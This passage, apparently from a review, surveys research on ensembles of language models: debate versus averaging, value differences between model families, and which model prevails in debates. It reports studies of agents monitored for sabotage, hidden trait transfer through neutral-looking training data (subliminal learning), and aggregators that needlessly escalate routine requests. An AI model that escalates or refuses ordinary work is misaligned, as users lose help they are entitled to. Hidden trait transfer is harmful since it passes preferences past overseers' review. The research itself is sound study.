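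The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, were 0.40 for the jar, 0.25 for the papers, 0.30 for suspicious behaviour and 0.29 for the forecasts. Cohen's d here is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. The paper also reports values as high as 6.7, but those come from comparing thousands of random subsamples of the same answers, so they don't describe the improvement in a typical group.

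The researchers tested clone groups on the jar and on 20 of the papers. Their effect sizes were 0.14 or less, and no improvement was statistically significant. In matching samples, mixed groups with the same number of agents and the same discussion procedure had effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.26. The comparison with averaging did not hold computation equal, because a discussion requires many model calls beyond the three initial answers.

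Discussion improved on averaging only in mixed groups, but this result doesn't show that mixing beats the best model. Gemini's average answer was more accurate than the mixed groups' answers on the jar and the World Cup, and Claude's was more accurate on the papers. Claude was also more accurate on suspicious behaviour, though the difference wasn't significant. In the jar task, three copies of Gemini also beat the mixed groups after discussion, with an effect size of 0.88.

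Differences in accuracy between members could explain part of the pattern. If discussion moves a group towards its most accurate member, a mixed group will do better than its members' average, while three copies of one model have no better member to follow. In the jar task, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found that seeing only the others' numbers also helped, but less than discussion did, so the messages themselves seem to have helped.

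One argument for mixing is that nobody could have known in advance which model would be best. Gemini was the best of the three on the jar and the World Cup but the worst on the papers and on suspicious behaviour. The argument is good when engineers have no test questions from their task. If they can first score the models on a few hundred such questions, they can usually identify the best model and repeat it.

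### Complementary models and the aggregator's skill

A weaker model is most useful when it correctly answers questions that the stronger one misses. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model B answers only 65 correctly, but these include 12 of the 20 that A misses. An aggregator that always picked the right answer when either model gave it would score 92.

If the aggregator picks the right answer in a share s of the 39 cases where exactly one model is right, the ensemble scores 53 + 39s. It beats A alone only if s is above 27/39, or 69 percent. Always choosing A's answer achieves exactly that share, so to do better the aggregator has to judge individual answers as well as know which model is stronger.

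The gains from Heter-MAD fit this account. Zhang, Cui and colleagues sorted questions by which of the two clone debates answered them correctly. They found that most of the improvement came from questions that only one of those debates had answered correctly. The mixed debate rarely succeeded where both had failed.

Li, Lin and colleagues tested a case that should favour mixing models. They combined questions from MMLU, CRUX and MATH so that each of their three specialised models was best on a third of the questions. Six proposals from the DeepSeek model, the best overall, scored 59.7 percent, while three from DeepSeek and three from the mathematics model scored 60.0 percent. Only two of the 13 mixtures beat the repeated model, and such small margins could be chance. Repeating the best model for each type of question scored 62.7 percent with the same aggregator. If a system can recognise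 the type of question, sending each question to the right specialist may be better than mixing the specialists.

They also added a second model after combining 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen, raised the score by around 2 percent. The DeepSeek code model, which was about 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5 percent. A somewhat weaker model can still help, as Grok 4 did in the forecasting tests, but only if its errors differ enough from the best model's to make up for its lower accuracy.

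The aggregator can also make poor use of good proposals from a single model. On MATH, the mathematics model scored 69.6 percent alone. The score fell to 68.4 when the general Qwen2 model combined six of the mathematics model's answers. It was 69.8 when the mathematics model combined its own answers, although it combined only three, and they were shorter. An aggregator weaker than its proposers may therefore make both mixing and repetition score lower than they could.

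Debates also lose correct answers in the final selection. Li, Duan and colleagues inspected 100 failed debates and found that in 17, a correct answer had appeared but was not selected. In 65, the agents had reinforced each other's mistakes. A better aggregator could have corrected those 17, but in most of the others it would have had no correct answer to choose.

### Where there is no answer key

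All these comparisons require a way to tell which model is best. If models are asked whether a carbon tax should put poor households ahead of cheap emission cuts, ranking their answers means taking a position on the question. The models have no accuracy to average, so nobody can calculate the quality term in the trade-off.

Some of the benchmarks already depend on such judgements. WizardLM's rank as the best of the six proposers on AlpacaEval partly reflects GPT-4's judgements of its answers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared the models' assessments of conference papers with the human reviewers' verdict, which they acknowledge is noisy. Discussion brought the models closer to that verdict, but they did not necessarily become better at judging which research is worth publishing.

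A developer who follows the accuracy results and repeats the best model gets every proposal from one model family. Self-MoA's 6.6-point gain measures how much that choice improved the judge's ratings, but not whether it narrowed the range of perspectives, because the score doesn't record which considerations the other five models raised. A mixed version might have offered users more perspectives, or its aggregator might have dropped the extra ones.

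Measuring how models change their answers is more useful here because it requires no answer key. After discussing the agent's behaviour in the sabotage cases, the models gave their ratings again in private, and 417 of the 447 ratings matched the group's agreed number exactly. The researchers knew which agents had a malicious goal, so they could show that this number was closer to the truth. If models converged in the same way on a question of values, that would show that they had come to agree, but not that the position they abandoned was worse.

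## How far the values of different model families differ

Averaging and cancelling can change an ensemble's values only where its components' values differ. Since questions of value have no answer key, researchers compare models with one another or with groups of people. Some researchers find clear differences between different developers' models, while others find that capable models are becoming more alike.

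### Forced conflicts between two values

The most extensive evidence of difference comes from the twelve-model test by Zhang and colleagues. They used more than 300,000 requests, and at least two models disagreed on most of them. To create the requests, they drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had collected from real conversations with Claude. Two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 turned each pair into a request, and also wrote versions in which the user already leaned towards one side. In one example, a user who has to address a board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph stating, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. A reply can't fully do the task as asked and also give sound business advice.

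Models often give inconsistent scores when asked for them directly, so Zhang and colleagues first had Claude 4 Opus describe a range of possible replies to each request, from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6). They then used this range as a rubric to score the twelve actual replies. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and took the larger as the measure of disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. For example, six models at 2 and six at 5 would give exactly 1.5.

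The share of requests on which at least two models disagreed is a poor measure of how often any particular pair disagreed. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and if each pair disagreed on 2 percent of requests, independently of the others, at least one pair would disagree on 74 percent of requests. The real rate for a typical pair is probably higher than 2 percent, because most of the models diverged on more than 70,000 requests.

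To compare developers, Zhang and colleagues filtered the requests further, keeping 43,960 varied ones with high disagreement, and had Claude 4 Opus name the values that each reply expressed more distinctively than the other replies. They sorted these values into 26 categories and counted them for each model. Claude models stood out for intellectual integrity and ethical responsibility, OpenAI models for professional excellence and efficiency, and Gemini and Grok for critical thinking. This method is good at finding contrasts, but it leaves out any value that all twelve replies express equally. Claude also influenced the results, since the list of values came from its conversations and a Claude model wrote the rubrics and named the values.

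Models from one developer can also differ a great deal. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least three points apart on 21,953 requests, and Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on 9,245. In one case, a user whose father had died asked for a letter in the father's voice, and three Claude models declined because it might blur important boundaries. Zhang and colleagues classed all three replies as outliers, meaning each was at least four points away from the replies of nine or more of the other eleven models. The other two Claude models must therefore have answered quite differently.

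Some differences come from outside the model. Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology requests than Claude 4 Sonnet, mainly because Anthropic had added a safety filter to it. The filter blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. A mixed ensemble that included Claude 4 Opus would receive the filter's refusals along with the model's own answers.

### Priorities in medical decisions

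*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) estimates models' values from their decisions in 50 medical dilemmas. Each case offers two reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Twelve models answered every case ten times in the role of an experienced physician, and 25 US physicians answered each case once.

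Four values come into conflict in the cases: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. For each value, a recommendation scores +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. If Δ is the first recommendation's score minus the second's, the method assumes that

log-odds of choosing the first = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄,

and finds the weights w that best fit a model's choices. Suppose an involuntary hold promotes the patient's benefit and violates autonomy, while discharge does the reverse. If a model's weights are 0.2 for benefit and 0.5 for autonomy, the log-odds of a hold are 2 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.6, so the model recommends a hold about 35 percent of the time. The researchers then convert the four weights into a profile of shares that add up to 1.

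Chandak and colleagues compared profiles using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two profiles from their midpoint. The divergence averaged 0.100 between two models and 0.114 between two physicians, so there is no sign that the models all share one set of priorities. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.064 to 0.040, so the models may vary somewhat more or less than the physicians do.

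A panel drawn from a varied group of models can still be one-sided, even if each model comes from a different company. GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro each gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 percent of the total weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 43.7 percent. Any weighted average of these four models' profiles would therefore give autonomy at most 12.8 percent. Adding Gemini 3 Pro, whose profile was among the closest to the physicians', would change the panel's balance more than adding another model like these four.

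On a typical case, 11 of the 12 models never changed their recommendation across ten answers, even where physicians were divided. A group of copies of one model would therefore rarely produce the other recommendation, while a group of models with different priorities might.

The profiles depend on judgements about which recommendation promotes which value. When eight physicians scored the recommendations again, any two of them gave the same score only 59 percent of the time on average. With the new scores, 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only 2 kept the same order of all four values. The models' order by distance from the physicians was more stable, so the evidence that models differ is stronger than the evidence for any one model's exact priorities.

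### Preferences of more capable models

The main evidence for convergence comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

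They then fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number that represents how much the model favours it. Because models sometimes contradict themselves, each utility is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84 percent of the time. Two models' lists of utilities can then be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and about 0 when they are unrelated.

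Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. In a separate test on 150 US policy proposals, most models had similar political preferences, which fits earlier reports that language models lean left. It may therefore be hard to find pairs of models whose political leanings cancel out.

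Part of the convergence could reflect more consistent choices rather than growing agreement. Less capable models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more noise, which lowers the measured similarity between models. If only half of the variation in each model's fitted utilities reflected stable preferences, two models with identical preferences would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

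Fitted utilities also predict behaviour only partly. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the most capable models chose the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They put 150,000 queries to each model and scored models and people on the same ten scales, which include tradition, achievement and concern for others' welfare. The models occupied a narrow region at the edge of the range of human values. Most were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers attribute this to training that makes models stable and controllable.

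Within that region, models from the same developer still resemble each other somewhat. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list the same three leading values for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6: stimulation, achievement and conformity. GPT-3.5 and the much later GPT-4.1 also share their three leading values, which are stimulation, self-direction and hedonism. Those of Gemini 2.5 Pro are universalism, hedonism and benevolence. These are too few models to show whether the patterns come from the developer or from differences in size and fine-tuning.

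### What sharing a developer adds

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often models from the same developer agree than models from different developers. It tested how nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta predict a user's choices. In the examples given to the model, a value is always paired with a superficial feature. For instance, a user repeatedly prefers an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test question swaps the styles, so the model has to predict whether the user will follow the value or the style.

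Models from the same developer made the same prediction 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for models from different developers. A statistical model estimated the difference at 3.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 6.8). The models followed the value in 30 percent of trials, so two models choosing independently at that rate would agree 58 percent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Most of the above-chance agreement between models from the same developer therefore also occurs between models from different developers, as it does for errors.

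These figures measure how models interpret someone else's preferences. A model that predicts that a user will follow the formal style may not itself favour formality over harm avoidance. Still, Ashkinaze and colleagues show that a mixed ensemble could consistently misread its users, since all nine models followed the style more often than the value.

### Similar answers to open questions

Two models can also offer similar ideas when a question has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such questions from real users to 25 models, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared these lists by cosine similarity. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a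 collection of iPhone cases.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues compared these results with randomly paired answers, which usually had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. But the random pairs mostly answered different questions, so their similarity was bound to be low. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same question that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the threshold that the original study used as a sign of convergence. Two people's different descriptions of the same phone case might also score highly, but neither study collected human answers.

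The original same-question pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so the topic doesn't explain all the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish that models are unusually alike, but they leave open whether they are.

They also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to fall into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5 percent used a river and 13.6 percent a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. In answers from 43 models that the original researchers supplied, the figures were 90.2 and 3.3 percent. The river is therefore the single dominant image, which still leaves a panel of models with little variety. If three answers were independent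 and each had an 80.5 percent chance of mentioning a river, all three would do so about half the time. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of the answers.

### Ordinary questions and selected conflicts

The studies disagree partly because they use different questions. Suppose two models agree on 95 percent of ordinary questions and on 50 percent of close conflicts between values. They would agree on 90.5 percent of a test with nine ordinary questions for every conflict, but on only 50 percent of a test made up entirely of conflicts.

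Zhang and colleagues compared developers on the requests that divided the models most. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes include many pairs that most models would rank in the same order. Two models can therefore have a high cosine similarity over the whole list but opposite preferences on a few close pairs, which may be the ones that matter for a carbon tax.

The studies also measure different parts of an answer. Two essays on a carbon tax can share most of their arguments and wording but recommend opposite policies, so their texts would look alike even though their priorities differ. Similarly, Chandak and colleagues found that the models' explanations in the medical cases mentioned, on average, 86 percent of the relevant values on the two sides, but their decisions still implied different priorities. If an aggregator merges explanations like these, the models may appear to agree until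 the aggregator has to choose a recommendation.

An operator can get a more useful answer by measuring how each model tends to handle the conflicts that arise in the operator's own service. Two models from one developer might differ more on those conflicts than two from rival companies. The operator also needs a reference point outside the panel, such as the physicians' decisions, because comparing the models only with each other can't reveal a bias they all share.

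### Where shared dispositions come from

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the preferences of capable models converge because the models are trained on much of the same text. A model that predicts this text well has to learn which outcomes people usually describe as good or bad.

Models also learn from each other's outputs. A developer that uses another company's model to write training examples passes on that model's usual emphasis and caveats along with its facts. Jiang, Chai and colleagues list such synthetic data and shared data sources as possible reasons for the overlap between families. They could not test either explanation because developers keep their training details secret.

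Preference training can narrow the range further. Many developers use a reward model, which predicts the ratings people would give. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people assessing each example, and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well where the raters disagreed about answers of similar quality. If several developers reward the answer with the broadest appeal, their models may all stop giving less common answers.

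If web text is the main cause of the similarity, models should already share preferences before post-training, but if preference training is the main cause, the similarity should grow during that stage. Comparing different companies' finished models can't separate these two causes, because each model has gone through both pretraining and preference training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

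Training on another model's outputs might also transfer traits that no reader could find in the text. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, trained on only those numbers, also came to favour owls. If this worked between families, a developer's model could pick up a rival model's preferences from data that looked neutral.

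In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why subliminal learning mostly works only between copies of one model. Instructing the teacher to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training a copy to predict those numbers shifts the copy's activity in nearly the same direction, so the copy also favours owls. In another model family, the direction that represents owls affects numbers differently, so the teacher's numbers don't push the student towards owls.

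Blank and colleagues tested this on ten traits with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from another family. They shifted each model along its own direction for a trait and measured whether it became better at predicting text that the other model had written with the same trait. Shifting OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Within the OLMo family, the shift helped two versions predict each other's text. They did not train a student from one family on the other's numbers, so the test supports their explanation but doesn't directly demonstrate a barrier.

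Such a barrier would stop only hidden signals. A model from any family can still learn the preference expressed in text that openly praises owls or always puts efficiency ahead of fairness.

Even between copies of one model, the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it with LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original numbers fixed and learns a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex this addition can be. The trait transferred best at intermediate ranks and did not transfer when the researchers trained all of the model's numbers.

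The wording around the question mattered too. In one test, Qwen was trained on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction included. At one rank, it mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when the same instruction preceded the test question, but in only 12.9 percent without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread. Blank and colleagues see it as one case of a more general process, though they also observed the transfer of traits only with low-rank training like LoRA. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method.

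## Which component's values prevail

When the models in an ensemble favour different considerations, the group's answer can fall between their positions or follow one model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this in debates between GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models judged disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. From 3,272 posts written in early 2025, Sachdeva and van Nuenen kept the 1,000 on which human commenters disagreed most, so the models probably disagreed more often than they would on typical everyday disputes.

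Each model chose one of five verdicts: the poster was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or the post gave too little information. It explained its choice in up to two paragraphs. The models were instructed to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and to change their minds if necessary, but not merely to reach agreement. No answer key exists for such disputes, so the experiment can show which verdicts prevailed but not whether they were right.

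### Parallel debate

In the parallel version, two models answered independently. If their verdicts differed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for at most four rounds. The table gives shares of the 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
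| GPT and Claude | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | – | – | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

The table omits two figures for the pair of Claude and Gemini because the three shares that Sachdeva and van Nuenen report for it add up to 103 percent.

GPT and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas and later agreed on 290 of them. GPT changed its verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 of the 290 agreements, or 98 percent, settled on GPT's first verdict. The other six could have settled on Gemini's first verdict or on a third one. If the group had weighted the two models equally, Gemini's first verdict would have prevailed in about half of the 290 agreements. It prevailed in at most 2 percent, so GPT dominated the agreed verdicts.

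This shifted the group's judgements towards clearing the poster. In its first verdicts, GPT cleared the poster and blamed the other party in 84.9 percent of the dilemmas. Gemini did so in 50.9 percent and blamed the poster alone in 35.2 percent. These differences did not cancel out, because Gemini was usually the one to change its verdict, most often from blaming the poster to clearing them.

GPT also prevailed over Claude. GPT changed its verdict in 31 of their debates, so at least 214 of the 245 late agreements, or 87 percent, settled on GPT's first verdict. Swapping GPT's partner is a rough test of dominance, because the partner's answers change while GPT's stay much the same. Neither Claude nor Gemini dominated the other. Each changed its verdict in about a third of the dilemmas, although the final shares of verdicts that blamed the poster or both sides were close to Claude's initial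 shares.

Gemini's judgements shifted before it read anything from another model. Alone, it cleared the poster in about 27 percent of the dilemmas, but under the debate instructions its first verdicts did so in 51 to 52 percent. Those first verdicts matched its solo verdicts only about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for GPT. The two sets of instructions differ in several ways, so the prospect of a debate may not be the only cause. Still, how a model behaves alone can be a poor guide to what it contributes to an ensemble.

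### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen distinguish two tendencies. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat the verdict it gave in the previous round. Conformity is its tendency to choose verdicts that have already appeared in the debate, with separate estimates for earlier rounds and for the current one. They give each possible verdict v a score:

score of v = θ + φ + αI + γ₁N₁ + γ₂N₂.

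Here θ is the model's general preference for v, and φ is how strongly the dilemma favours v. I is 1 if the model gave v in the previous round and 0 otherwise. N₁ is the number of times v appeared in earlier rounds, and N₂ is the number of times it has appeared so far in the current round. The probability of v is proportional to e raised to its score. The table gives each estimate, followed in brackets by the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a verdict.

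| Model | Inertia, α | Conformity to earlier rounds, γ₁ | Conformity within a round, γ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 (8.31) | 0.26 (1.30) | 2.22 (9.20) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.48 (4.39) | 0.39 (1.47) | 0.03 (1.03) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.02 (2.76) | −0.01 (0.99) | 1.65 (5.21) |

Suppose only two verdicts are plausible, and a model would otherwise be equally likely to give either. GPT repeats its own verdict from the previous round 89 percent of the time, Claude 81 percent and Gemini 73 percent. If another model has just given the opposite verdict in the current round, GPT's chance of repeating itself falls to 47 percent and Gemini's to 35 percent, while Claude's stays at 81 percent. These figures leave out the smaller effect of verdicts from earlier rounds.

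In a parallel debate, no model speaks before another in the same round, so GPT's strong tendency to conform within a round has no effect. More complex versions of the formula lowered most of the estimates but left the differences between the models mostly unchanged.

### Speaking in turn

In the second version of the debate, the models spoke in turn, and each read the verdicts already given in that round. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90 percent of debates ended in the first round, compared with about 40 percent when GPT spoke first. The two models had agreed on 66 percent of the dilemmas when they answered independently. GPT therefore moved towards Claude when it spoke second, whereas Claude seems to have disagreed more often after reading GPT's verdict. Gemini agreed with whichever model spoke before it in about 90 percent of debates.

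GPT seems to defend a verdict it has already given, but to adopt another model's verdict if it hasn't yet given its own. It dominated parallel debates, yet accepted many of Claude's verdicts when it read them before giving its own. The quality of GPT's arguments doesn't seem to explain this difference, because better arguments should have prevailed in either format.

When all three models spoke in turn, almost every debate ended in agreement. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70 percent of the verdicts cleared the poster, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude. An engineer who sets the speaking order therefore influences the group's judgements, perhaps without intending to.

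Instructions changed how often the models yielded in parallel debates, but GPT still yielded least. When the instructions made agreement as important as correctness, every model changed its verdict more often, and the share of debates between GPT and Gemini that ended without agreement fell from 17.4 to 7.3 percent. With instructions to focus on convincing their opponent, that share rose to 23.9 percent.

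Language models don't all switch from stubborn to conforming as GPT did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, whose inertia of 2.29 was slightly higher than GPT's, but hearing a verdict earlier in the round roughly halved DeepSeek's odds of giving the same one. A model that changes its verdict easily also doesn't necessarily move towards its partner's. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45 percent of dilemmas, more often than any other model, yet 28 to 31 percent of its debates ended without agreement, compared with 8 to 15 percent for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

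GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now outdated, and later models from the same developers may behave differently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen caution that their findings may not apply to models that reason at length before they answer, as newer models usually do. They also ran each debate only once, so the debate over any single dilemma could end differently on another run.

### The values in the explanations

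The models' explanations give some evidence of the values behind their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen selected 48 values from a catalogue based on real conversations with Claude, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each explanation with up to five of them. GPT appealed to personal boundaries, autonomy and honest communication more often than its partners did. Claude appealed more to constructive dialogue, reconciliation and emotional intelligence, and Gemini also favoured empathetic communication.

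Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured the overlap between two explanations by dividing the number of values found in both by the number found in at least one. Two explanations that each list five values and share three have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. For GPT and Gemini, the average overlap was 0.42 in rounds where they agreed on the verdict and 0.27 in rounds where they disagreed. It rose from 0.27 to 0.42 in debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, but only from 0.23 to 0.27 in debates that never reached agreement. The other pairs of models showed much the same pattern.

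When Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts in exchanges with GPT, they often adopted its appeals to personal liberty. When GPT changed its verdict, it most often adopted empathy, but it adopted no value from Gemini to a statistically significant degree.

This convergence doesn't show that GPT's values persuaded the other models. A model that switches to clearing the poster has to justify its new verdict, and the easiest justification is often the one its opponent just gave. The debate also doesn't change the models' weights, so each model starts the next dilemma with the same dispositions as before. The labels are also rough, since a human annotator's lists had an average overlap of only 0.53 with the automatic ones.

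A model can also invoke a value more often without changing how the debate goes. When the models were instructed to emphasise empathy, GPT appealed to it in 47.7 percent of its messages to Gemini, up from 24.4 percent, but the patterns of agreement and changed verdicts stayed largely the same. Someone who judges a mixed ensemble by the values it mentions could therefore miss which model's verdicts prevail.

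### The aggregator's hidden rule

In a system with an aggregator, one component can prevail even if the others never give way, because the aggregator decides how much each recommendation counts, usually without a written rule. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) tested eight models as aggregators by counting how often each followed a recommendation that only one adviser had made.

The study used 600 situations built from public sources such as accident investigations and emergency-management records. In each, someone with a defined job receives a request, written in four versions, and must cooperate, refuse or escalate (pass the decision to a higher authority). Three specialists give advice: one looks for broken rules, one for hidden harm and one for a need for outside approval. If they disagree, each can revise its advice after reading the others'. A final responder then reads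 their recommendations and reasons and decides.

Each tested model apparently filled all four roles, so each group consisted of copies of one model with different instructions. The table shows how often the final responder followed a recommendation from a single specialist.

| Model | Lone call to escalate | Lone call to cooperate | Lone call to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | 0.7% | 40.6% |
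| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.6% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 69.8% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 42.4% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 29.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.4% | 5.2% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 80.5% | 4.6% |

A majority vote would never follow a lone recommendation when the other two specialists agree. Mistral followed most lone recommendations to escalate but almost none to cooperate, so one specialist was usually enough to trigger a second opinion. Llama 3.2 3B nearly always followed a lone recommendation to cooperate, and the smaller Qwen model nearly always followed a lone recommendation to refuse. Sheshanarayana and Magar conclude that no model treats the three kinds of advice alike, though Llama 3.1 8B comes fairly close.

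How often a model followed a lone call to escalate also depended on the specialist's role. Mistral and the larger Qwen model followed these calls most often when the specialist in outside approval made them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 responded most to the specialist in hidden harm.

In 72 percent of the cases where Mistral followed a lone call to escalate, escalation was the wrong decision according to the benchmark's labels. Giving extra weight to a lone warning can be sensible when a missed danger is much worse than a delay, but the instructions warned the final responder not to escalate merely because the specialists disagreed. In one case, an analyst asked a librarian at a national-security library to find some reports. Two specialists recommended helping, and the third recommended seeking higher approval because the subject was security. Qwen2.5-32B, as the final responder, escalated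 this routine request.

On average, single models unnecessarily escalated 3.8 percent of the cases that called for cooperation or refusal, while the groups escalated 28.3 percent. A majority vote over the specialists' first recommendations reduced the rate from 45.7 to 15.3 percent for Mistral and from 46.0 to 17.4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. The final responder probably caused part of the difference, but the vote also excluded the specialists' later revisions and cases where all three disagreed. Every specialist searched for reasons not to comply, so a more balanced panel might escalate less.

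If aggregators behave similarly in mixed ensembles, small differences between components could have large effects. Suppose three models from different families each recommend escalating 5 percent of routine requests, independently of one another. Exactly one model would recommend escalation on 13.5 percent of requests. An aggregator that followed a lone recommendation to escalate as often as Mistral, and always followed two or more, would escalate about 10 percent of all routine requests. A majority vote among the same three models would escalate only 0.7 percent. Researchers would still have to check whether a model weighs advice from other families as it weighs advice from its own copies.

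### How a changed value spreads

A component's influence also depends on how readily the other models adopt the values in its answers. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this for 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire. For each value they asked ten yes-or-no questions, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 for rejection to 10 for full support. The target model read replies from five other agents before it answered. Liu and colleagues pushed some of those replies towards one extreme and fitted the line

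y = βx + c,

where x is the average score of the replies the target read and y is the target's own score. A model with a β of 0 ignores its peers, while one with a β of 1 moves as far as they do. Averaged over all the values, β was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Liu and colleagues did not test exchanges between these models, but a calculation suggests what could happen. Suppose Gemma starts at 0 on some value and Llama at 10, and each would keep its score if the other agreed with it. If they keep responding to each other at their average rates, Gemma settles at 5.1 and Llama at 8.4, which raises their average from 5 to 6.7. Llama, the less susceptible model, moves the group towards its own position, as GPT did in the parallel debates, but the result here is still a weighted average of the two starting scores.

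Susceptibility also varies by value. Qwen3-8B's values were hard to change on true friendship and self-discipline, but much easier to change on detachment, being influential and preserving one's public image. The same model's values could therefore prevail in an ensemble on friendship but not on public image.

Peers influenced Qwen3-8B more when they expressed a value in varied ways than when their replies were nearly identical, even though the average score was about the same. Models from different families might therefore influence one another more than copies do if their wording differs, though the variety in this test came from different prompts.

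Liu and colleagues studied how a changed value spreads through networks of Qwen3-8B copies, so these results come from clone groups. In one network, every agent read the replies of all five agents in the previous layer, and only the first layer received the altered replies. If the fitted line held at every layer, each layer would multiply the change by β. After four layers, 92 percent of the change would remain for a value with a β of 0.98, 12 percent for one with 0.59 and less than 1 percent for one with 0.28. The experiments showed the same order, with changes in the most susceptible values lasting longest.

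An altered agent had more influence when it was central to the network or when its replies could reach more of the final agents. It had less influence when it read replies from many unaltered agents, which diluted the change. Liu and colleagues also tested a writing task with a planner, a drafter and a reviser, in which only the planner was told to favour a value. The value passed through the other two with a loss of at most 0.11 points on the rating scale. An aggregator may therefore carry on a value from the first draft even though it writes the final text.

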